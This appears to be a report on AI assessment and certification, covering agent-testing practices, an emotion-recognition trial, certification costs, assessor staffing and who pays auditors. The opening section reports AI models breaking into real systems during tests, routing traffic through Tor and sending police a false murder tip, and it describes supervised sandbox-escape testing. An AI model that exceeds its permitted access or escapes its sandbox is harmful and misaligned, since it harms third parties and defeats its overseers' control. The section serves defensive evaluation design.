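In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that one outside evaluation partner had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had left it open. A small laboratory could easily make the same mistakes.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). With small changes, they would suit a laboratory that certifies agents:

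1. Run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. Allow a connection only to the model's own interface, keep the access keys outside the sandbox, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
2. Before the evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
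3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways round.
4. State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and phrase them as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. Give the monitor the scope of the test, so that it can stop a run that goes outside and alert a person.

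The fourth practice also makes results easier to interpret. A model that has been told it is offline may treat a real website as part of the simulation. The assessor then cannot tell whether the model would attack a website it had identified as real.

Live monitoring matters because later reviews are slow and can miss incidents. AISI noticed its incident only when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the false murder tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

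Some agents cannot do their job offline. To test one that books hotel rooms, the laboratory can build copies of booking sites and supply dummy payment cards. If the test needs a real website, the laboratory should get the owner's permission and block every other address. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI now requires a justification for it. The laboratory should also reset the environment after each run so that nothing an agent leaves behind affects the next run.

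A copied website has fewer surprises than a real one, so the agent may do better in the test than in real use. The certificate should state that the laboratory used copies, and the agent should be monitored closely during its first months of real use. Testing on copies is still much better than running an untested agent on other people's websites.

### A trial on facial emotion recognition

Few published accounts cover an AI assessment from start to finish. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software behind RIOT, an art installation that films viewers' faces and changes the plot of a film according to their emotions. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed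 only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time. This was a first-party assessment because they rebuilt and improved the software themselves.

The original software was no longer under development, so they recreated it as closely as they could and tested that version first. It had to classify faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. They then trained a larger model on more varied images and repeated the assessment.

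| Measure | Recreated original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% (60% required) |
| Confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy, a measure of indecision | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The most useful finding was that the first version's confidence was barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four emotions, even though it was right more than half the time. Its entropy was almost at the maximum of 1.39. The original documentation reported only accuracy, so nobody reading it would have noticed the low confidence. This is good evidence for running the system as well as reading the file.

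Autischer and colleagues are only partly right to treat the second version's higher confidence as a sign of reliability. If 78.7% is its average confidence over all the test images, the software is now overconfident, because only 68% of its predictions are right. An assessor should ask for calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The rise in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the second test included images from an additional collection.

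Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. By race, it ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for Caucasian ones. The researchers call these gaps acceptable but give no numerical limit. They used software to assign each face to a race, gender and age group, so some faces may be in the wrong group.

The software passed even though its accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over and 54.89% on blurred images, both below the 60% required overall. The researchers explain that they could not find more images of older people, that older people are not the installation's main audience, and that the operators can prevent blur. That's a fair judgement for an art installation, but it would be indefensible for software in a care home, and the researchers agree that the gap would then have to be closed before certification. A third-party certificate would at least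 have to list people aged 70 and over among its exclusions.

The trial shows that a small team can use a general catalogue to find and correct real faults. Because one team made the software, chose what to measure and decided what was acceptable, the trial does not show that two assessors would reach the same verdict. The pass also has no legal effect, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

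### The TRUSTED AI scheme in Austria

Companies can already buy an outside assessment of an AI system. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, developed a scheme called TRUSTED AI with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre, and Johannes Kepler University Linz. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the three partners, described the scheme in a September press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).

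The assessment tests whether a system is good enough for a defined use. It covers performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. A customer can start with a review of its current position and an analysis of what is missing, then have technical inspections, and finally apply for a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. TRUSTIFAI says the method has been used in many projects and that its experts sit on the committees writing the standards for the AI Act.

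The design is sensible because it ties the result to a defined use and combines technical tests with a look at how the developer works. But the press release is a sales document, and it doesn't give pass marks, sample sizes or the number of certificates issued. Its claim that the tests are objective and reproducible would be more convincing with results from two laboratories testing the same system.

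If a supplier shows a hospital a TRUSTED AI certificate, the hospital should ask what the requirement was, how many independent cases were tested, how many failures were allowed and what the result was for each group of patients. It should also ask who did the gap analysis, because TRUSTIFAI offers to help companies prepare and TÜV AUSTRIA, one of its owners, decides whether they pass. The two need to show how they keep the advice separate from the decision.

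## What an assessment costs and who can staff it

Large samples, skilled attackers and independent reviewers all cost money, mostly for people's time. Besides the assessor's hours on the test or audit, the fee has to cover writing the report, reviewing it and making the certification decision, as well as the assessment body's accreditation and insurance. The client's own staff may spend more time preparing than the assessors spend on the whole job.

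### The parts of a price

Assessor days are the largest cost of a management-system audit. A product assessment needs more days from specialists who can build a test, attack a language model or judge an X-ray. Computing costs vary enormously. Asking a chatbot 840 short questions may cost a few euros, but an agent can work on one task for hours. At an assumed €20 a run, attempting 299 tasks three times each would cost €17,940.

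Accreditation overhead includes the accreditation body's fees, the assessor's internal audits and its staff training. Insurance can also be a large cost. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to their clients' turnover. A small certifier that wins one very large client may therefore need much more cover. The standard costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025), but India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of its requirements in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

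A quotation seldom includes the work of the client's own staff, who have to write procedures, collect records, sit through interviews and correct nonconformities. If the client hires a consultant to help, it has to use a different firm from the certifier, because ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits.

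Certifiers must tell clients what they charge for the application, the first certification and keeping the certificate. A buyer should compare all three, because a cheap first audit may be followed by expensive surveillance audits.

### How certifiers set the number of audit days

For quality management, certifiers start from a table in MD 5, a mandatory document of the former accreditation association IAF. The table gives a number of audit days for each range of staff numbers, and the certifier adjusts that number for complexity and risk. A company with 46 to 65 people starts at five days for its first audit. In the equivalent table for information security, in the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, a company of that size starts at ten days.

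Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 has its own method for calculating audit time for AI management systems. According to NABCB's checklist, the total must include time for writing the report and for the auditors to confer. The certifier must add time if it has to check corrections to nonconformities. It may split the days among several auditors but may not reduce the total, and travel time does not count toward it. It must also record how long the audit took and why, so a client who gets a surprisingly low quote can ask for the calculation.

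The rules are less clear about whether technical experts' time counts toward the audit days. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, excludes it, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the audit team and any experts on site. An expert works under an auditor's direction and cannot replace one, so a careful certifier quotes experts' days as an extra.

A client can legitimately save money by combining the AI audit with an information security audit, since much of the documentation overlaps. The certifier can also avoid travel by working remotely, if it first analyses the risks and records its reasons.

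### What an auditor has to know

NABCB's checklist sets out what ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the people who do the work.

| Role | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Education to university level or equivalent; at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection and one year related to AI; 24 hours of audit training; ten audit days or three management-system audits in the last five years, under supervision |
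| Team leader | All of the above, plus an active part in every stage of three management-system audits; supervised experience with an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
| Reviewer of the audit report; people who hear appeals | The same as an auditor |
| Person who makes the decision | More general knowledge is enough if someone else reviews the report |

Every auditor needs to understand AI, the law that applies to it and the client's business. The team as a whole must also know all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and understand bias, data quality and software development. It must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Few people can do all of this, so the standard lets a team share the more specialised knowledge.

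Team leaders must have conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but hardly anyone had done so when ISO published this requirement in July 2025. Experience of three information-security audits can therefore count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. A certifier that enters the market in 2028 will need access to someone with the ISO/IEC 42001 experience.

These requirements are reasonable for auditing procedures, but meeting them would not qualify anyone to test a model. A person could spend the required year writing AI policies and never run a test. The requirements also leave a lot to the auditor's judgement, because ISO/IEC 42001 is so general. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports one auditor's complaint that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria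 with either a tiny or an enormous effort.

### A quotation for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose a company with 50 staff and one office sells software that ranks job applicants. It has no certificates and wants one that covers all its staff. The quotation below assumes €1,400 for an auditor day and €2,000 for a specialist day, before tax. It also assumes that the certifier calculates ten audit days, the same number as in the older information-security table. A buyer should replace these figures with those the certifier quotes.

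| Item | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First audit, including the report | 10 auditor days | €14,000 |
| Specialist in recruitment software | 1 specialist day | €2,000 |
| Checking corrections | 1 auditor day | €1,400 |
| Review and decision | 1 auditor day | €1,400 |
| Application, accreditation and insurance | Fixed charge | €1,200 |
| Travel | Allowance | €1,000 |
| **Total for the first certificate** | | **€21,000** |

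The certifier must then return for surveillance in each of the next two years. If each visit takes about a third as long as the first audit, it might cost €6,500 including review and travel, which would bring the total to €34,000. To keep the certificate, the company must also pay for a recertification audit in the third year.

Preparation could easily cost more than the certifier's first bill. If one employee works on it half-time for six months and colleagues contribute another 40 days, it takes about 100 working days. At €450 a day, that is €45,000, more than twice the bill. A company that already has an information-security certificate would need fewer days because it has procedures for audits, documents and corrections.

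### A quotation for testing a bank's assistant

A product assessment costs more because the assessor has to run the system and try to break it. For example, the laboratory might ask the bank's assistant 840 questions about fees, then have two testers spend ten working days each trying to extract another customer's data.

The day rates are the same as before. A person needs three minutes to mark an answer, and a second person marks a fifth of the answers again. The marking takes about seven days in all.

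| Item | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, test plan and documents | 5 assessor days | €7,000 |
| Building the question set and test environment | 5 specialist days | €10,000 |
| Marking the answers | 7 assessor days | €9,800 |
| Adversarial testing | 20 specialist days | €40,000 |
| Use of the model and computers | Allowance | €1,000 |
| Retesting after the bank fixes a fault | 4 specialist days | €8,000 |
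| Report | 4 assessor days | €5,600 |
| Independent review and decision | 2 assessor days | €2,800 |
| Accreditation, insurance and security | Fixed charge | €4,000 |
| Travel | Allowance | €800 |
| **Total** | | **€89,000** |

The attackers' time accounts for almost half the price. Another laboratory could offer the same certificate for €57,000 by giving its attackers two days each, so the bank should compare the time spent on testing as well as the total prices.

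The bank also has to prepare its documents, provide test accounts and fix what the testers find. If the scheme owner supplies the questions and the test environment, later customers can avoid much of the €10,000 cost of building them. Using an AI model to mark the answers would save some of the €9,800, although people would still have to check its work.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it forecast that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. It expected verification to add another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission that year put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000.

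Those forecasts are more than five years old, and the law has changed since. The verification figure would buy only two to five auditor days at the rates assumed above. That might be enough to check a simple system's documents, but it would not pay for adversarial testing. Even a basic Common Criteria evaluation used to cost more than $100,000.

Reliable prices for Annex VII certificates will take time to emerge, because the duty to obtain one does not begin until December 2027. Medical-device makers can already consult the standard fees that EU law requires notified bodies to publish, but an hourly rate is of limited use without an estimate of the hours. A survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, with figures for the end of 2025, found that only 16 of 53 notified bodies had a system that could report what certification costs.

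### What happened with medical devices

In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and for diagnostic tests, the IVDR. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. The MDR began to apply in May 2021. By March 2023, only 39 notified bodies had a designation under either regulation. That month the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

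*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, shows how far certificates lagged behind applications. Team-NB's members issue about four-fifths of the certificates.

| End of year | MDR applications so far | MDR certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
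| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The latest official figures cover every notified body up to 28 February 2026. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), done for the European Commission, counted 53 bodies, 31,902 MDR applications and 18,010 certificates. The difference between applications and certificates does not equal the number of applications still pending, because one application can lead to several certificates. The applications also include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and cases that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused.

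Waiting times are better evidence of the shortage. For about two-thirds of applications, the manufacturer and the notified body signed a contract within two months, but the assessment took much longer. Among the bodies that had issued certificates for both a quality system and a product, 51% typically needed 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, 31% needed 19 to 24 months, and 10% needed longer. Certificates for a quality system alone took less time, but 62% of bodies still needed 13 to 18 months.

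Manufacturers caused much of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an official survey from August 2025, reports that manufacturers held the file for 58% of the time and notified bodies for 42%. By February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of the files they received were complete. Incomplete files made up a quarter of the stated reasons for refusal, and a shortage of staff or other resources at the notified body only about 6%.

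That last figure does not show that staffing was adequate, because a busy notified body can accept an application and work on it slowly. At the end of 2025, the notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessors and another 1,301 full-time staff in administration and support. They had 13,619 MDR clients, or fewer than three per full-time-equivalent assessor. Even so, most bodies needed more than a year to issue a certificate.

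It is uncertain whether output is still growing. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, from a society for regulatory specialists, reports that the running total of certificates rose by 45% in 2025 after doubling in 2024. Subtracting one year's MDR total from the next shows that Team-NB's members issued about 4,300 MDR certificates in 2025, down from 4,800 in 2024. But the official count rose from about 5,200 in the year ending in February 2025 to 5,800 in the year ending in February 2026. Some bodies changed how they count, which may explain part of the difference.

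Expensive and slow certification can also lead companies to withdraw products. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the regulations. Some of those products may have been unsafe or barely profitable, but others were probably useful to patients. Small companies are especially vulnerable because they spread a similar fee over fewer sales, and about 90% of the notified bodies' MDR clients are small or medium-sized.

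The same could happen with AI. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI. If assessing an AI system takes 13 to 18 months, a developer that needs a certificate by August 2028 would need to sign a contract between February and July 2027. For a biometric system due in December 2027, the window was June to November 2026, which has already passed. AI assessments may be quicker because there are far fewer biometric systems than medical devices, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

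### Training assessors before there are clients

An assessment body must show that its staff are competent before it can sell accredited certificates, so it pays for their training before they bring in any income. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a newcomer to auditing needs three days of training and perhaps ten days of supervised audits. The trainee's time does not count towards the audit days a client needs. At €1,400 a day, the body loses €18,200 of income over those 13 days for each trainee who could otherwise have done paid work. It also pays for the course and the supervisor's time.

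Established certifiers have an advantage because their trainees can gain audit experience on the quality or information-security audits they already sell. A new firm that specialises in AI may understand models better but has no such audits for trainees to work on. It can hire experienced auditors, if it can afford them, or persuade an existing certifier to take its trainees.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI disappear. Assurance includes certification, but also internal checks, software tools and advice. Independent assessors make up only a small part of the market, so these figures show little about how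 many people could carry out a certification.

Employers struggle to find people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics and standards, according to *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. They have to train auditors themselves because practical courses are scarce and expensive. A firm that trains an auditor risks losing them to a competitor that paid nothing for the training, so every firm has a reason to train too few.

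Groves and colleagues reached similar conclusions from interviews with 15 people who assess AI, write standards or train assessors. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. They favoured mixed teams, but a small firm may have to hire more people than its income can support. The specialists also need to understand one another. An engineer, for example, may not know how to turn a legal idea of discrimination into a measurement.

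Assessors' skills do not always transfer from one type of AI to another. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An assessor trained on hiring software may therefore need substantial retraining to test an agent. The study had only 15 interviewees, so it is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

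### Why AI companies can pay more

AI developers want to hire many of the people that assessment bodies need. An engineer who slightly improves a popular product can increase a developer's income from millions of customers, but an engineer at an assessment body brings in only what clients pay for each day of work.

Suppose an AI company offers a tester €250,000 a year. An assessment body that matched the offer might charge clients for only 130 days of the tester's time a year, since the rest goes to training, holidays and unbilled preparation. The salary alone would cost about €1,920 per chargeable day. If overheads add another 50%, the body has to charge almost €2,900 a day, and the quotation for the bank's assistant rises from €89,000 to about €115,000.

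Developers can also offer their employees shares. An assessment body cannot pay its staff in shares of the companies they assess, because they would no longer be independent. Staff who come from a developer may have to sell their shares in it or take no part in assessing it.

An assessment body can still compete for people who want to work on many different systems, prefer independence or dislike the developers' working hours. It could also split the work so that expensive specialists only design the tests and investigate odd results, while less experienced assessors run the tests and check documents. That keeps the cost down, but the less experienced assessors may not recognise an odd result.

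### Sharing specialists and subcontracting

Several assessment bodies can share one specialist. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, but the general standard does not treat hiring an individual as outsourcing. The contractor must accept the certifier's rules on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose past links with the client. Someone who has advised the client on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing it. In a small field, this rule may exclude the people who know the technology best.

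At the end of 2025, contractors did 23% of the assessment work at notified bodies for medical devices, or 1,132 of 4,897 full-time equivalents. Their share shrank in the second half of the year, as contractor full-time equivalents fell by 11% and the bodies' own assessment staff grew by 4%. Contractors can fill a gap for a few months, but they do not increase the number of qualified people if several bodies book the same ones.

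### Public money and professional registration

The UK government has set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July and described grants for research, prototypes and pilots. Better tools could make each assessor more productive, but the fund does not directly pay trainees' wages. Split equally among the market's 524 companies, it would give each about £21,000, roughly the cost of training one auditor in the calculation above.

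The roadmap also considered how buyers could recognise a competent assessor. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from a professional body for accountants, explains the options and their drawbacks:

- **Certifying or registering individuals.** A qualification would help buyers judge staff and give people a career path. But few suitable courses exist, and the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.
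- **Certifying a method.** A firm could obtain a certificate for its bias audits or performance tests. This would make work more consistent fairly quickly, but small firms might not be able to afford it. Time and cost kept many firms out of similar schemes for cybersecurity.
- **Accrediting organisations.** UKAS would accredit assessment firms, but there are few standards to check them against.

Accreditation is the most practical place to start because the institutions already exist, and UKAS has a project to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. But accreditation alone would not produce more assessors.

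techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assessors need from clients. More than 12,000 people already worked in the UK AI assurance market, but at the launch they had no agreed skills framework or professional body. The consortium may later develop a certificate, probably for AI auditors first.

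Groves and colleagues are cautious about such certificates. Experienced assessors may see no reason to take an exam, so the certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the work. Training bodies such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already certify AI auditors, and buyers may be unable to tell which certificates require real ability. Several interviewees also thought their own organisation should run the certification. Groves and colleagues recommend separate modules for different skills and sectors, which would let an assessor of medical software add a qualification for testing AI agents. Separate modules are better than one general certificate, provided candidates have to run a test and defend its result.

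### AI tools for document review

AI tools could reduce the work of reading technical files. A tool can check whether a file contains every required document, find contradictions between the manual and the test report, and point the assessor to the relevant page. Manufacturers could use the same tool before they apply. This might save more time than speeding up the assessor's work, because so many files arrive incomplete.

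RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, which covers a panel at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026, reports that notified bodies are already trying such tools. RAPS's *Experts* reports that speakers on another panel there considered specialised tools very useful for medical-device regulation and thought they saved time and money. They also stressed that subject experts have to stay in control.

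A tool that reads only the file can't detect that the developer left out an embarrassing test. It may also accept a well-written explanation that an expert would question, and developers can use AI to write documents that pass its checks. The assessment body should therefore try the tool on old files with known faults, count the faults it misses, and have a person read a random sample of the files it passes. The body also needs the client's permission before giving confidential documents to an outside AI provider.

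## Who pays the assessor, and how payment affects the findings

In most certification schemes, the organisation seeking the certificate chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The client gains from a pass, and if it fails, it can hire a more lenient assessor the next year. An assessor that fails many clients will therefore tend to lose business to one that fails few, even if no client asks for leniency.

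Brundage and colleagues warn that this competition can turn audits into "rubber stamping", and that the bias may be unconscious. AI assessments leave plenty of room for such bias. An assessor who would never falsify a score may still decide that two days of test attacks are enough for a client they like, or that a strange answer was not a failure.

### The case for letting the client pay

Having developers choose and pay their assessors has some advantages. Developers and their customers bear the cost, rather than taxpayers who may never use the product. Developers can pick an assessor that understands their technology, and competition keeps prices down. Defenders also argue that leniency is too risky for assessors, who could lose their reputation and accreditation and be sued by injured people.

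The risk of losing other business deters an assessor from leniency only if a bad certificate is likely enough to come to light. Suppose an assessor expects to earn €10,000 profit a year from a client for five more years, so a wrongful pass protects €50,000. If discovery would cost the assessor €500,000 in other business, a wrongful pass loses money on average only when the chance of discovery is above 10% (50,000 divided by 500,000). Buyers seldom repeat an assessor's tests, so the chance may be well below that.

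### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could cause serious pollution must submit a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although there were safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

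The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
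| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the readings matched the repeats |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

To measure false reporting, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the ordinary system near the end of the second year. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with almost three-quarters between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

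Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to it than at its other plants. The drop therefore did not happen simply because more honest firms replaced dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator threatened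 closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

### What the experiment can and cannot tell AI certifiers

The experiment introduced random assignment, the higher fixed fee, the central pool and the repeat visits together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and audit as before if there were no repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if firms chose their own auditors.

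The accuracy bonus came a year later, so its effect can be roughly estimated separately. When it began, reported pollution jumped at plants in the reformed group and stayed flat at the others. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

For AI, the experiment is good evidence that the same assessor can report quite differently when the client neither chooses nor pays it and somebody checks its work. The 80% figure should not be carried over, because everyone involved in Gujarat already thought the audits were unreliable, which left a lot to correct. Accredited laboratories elsewhere may start from a better position. The audits were also compulsory, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can withdraw if it dislikes the assessor it is assigned.

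Some AI assessments would be easier to repeat than a test of a factory's smoke, which changes from day to day, because a laboratory can store the exact version of a chatbot and ask it the same questions again. Others would be harder to repeat. Two skilled attackers will often find different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either was careless. A frontier developer's auditor may also need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, but caution that the effect could fade over a longer period if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

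### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

An assessor can also miss a fraud without falsifying anything. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body it had hired. In late 2002 PIP began filling implants with a gel other than the approved Nusil gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. According to DW, more than 500,000 women in 65 countries received faulty implants.

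TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and approved the implant's design in 2004. Its auditors visited regularly but told PIP when they were coming. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify procedures, not to test the final products, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

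France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld a finding that PIP's auditors had missed something obvious. They had inspected the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The records showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. PIP had deleted its purchases of the other gel from the database but had not invented any purchases of Nusil. Comparing the gel bought with the implants made would have revealed the problem, and a call to the supplier would have confirmed it. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the other gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

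The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under EU law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law.

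French courts took years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that judgment in October 2018. It reasoned that auditors who said they had checked the raw-material records should have investigated further (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court*, 2019). In February 2021 the appeal court found the company liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model.

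A Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland liable that May, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports a later award to 13 women, averaging €16,555. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of a breach but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The appeal court in that case had held the company responsible for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Cour de cassation ruled again in January 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

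The courts based these rulings on what the auditors failed to check, not on who paid them, so the case does not prove that the fee influenced the audits. It does weaken the argument that liability keeps assessors careful, because almost eleven years passed between the discovery of the fraud and the first appeal ruling against TÜV Rheinland. A manager who wants to keep a client may not worry much about a judgment that could be a decade away.

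AI assessors could run a cheap check by comparing two sets of records that the client had no reason to falsify together. If a developer declares three training runs, its computing bills should roughly match the cost of three runs. If it claims to test every release, the number of test reports should match the number of releases.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Philanthropists and AI companies fund most AI assessment organisations today. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

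| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | Assessors compete to be lenient |
| Assignment | The scheme owner | The developer, through a fixed fee to the owner | The owner wants more certificates and avoids strict assessors |
| Pooled levy | The pool's administrator | All developers in the scheme | The largest payers gain influence, or leave |
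| Buyers | One buyer or a group | The buyers | Each waits for another to pay; the developer refuses access |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer ignores harm that its policy does not cover |
| Government grants | The funder or the assessor | Taxpayers | The grant ends, and the assessor goes looking for clients |
| Government laboratory | The government | Taxpayers | Budgets and political priorities change |

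Assigning assessors to developers is the smallest change, and it removes the developer's main source of power over the assessor. The developer still pays, but it can't reward a lenient firm with another contract. The scheme owner should charge for the application whatever the result, so it earns nothing extra from a pass. The EU has adopted a version of this for the AI systems that the European Commission supervises, but the rules don't apply yet, so there are no results.

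It is better for buyers to pay the assessor than for sellers to, because buyers want to know about faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But buyers find it hard to organise. If ten hospitals split the cost of an €89,000 assessment, each would pay €8,900, but an eleventh could read the result for free. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, say that small firms that build on a large company's model often have to accept it on a "take it or leave it" basis. They want the model's developer to undergo the assessment, since the cost is minimal for a company that spends millions on training.

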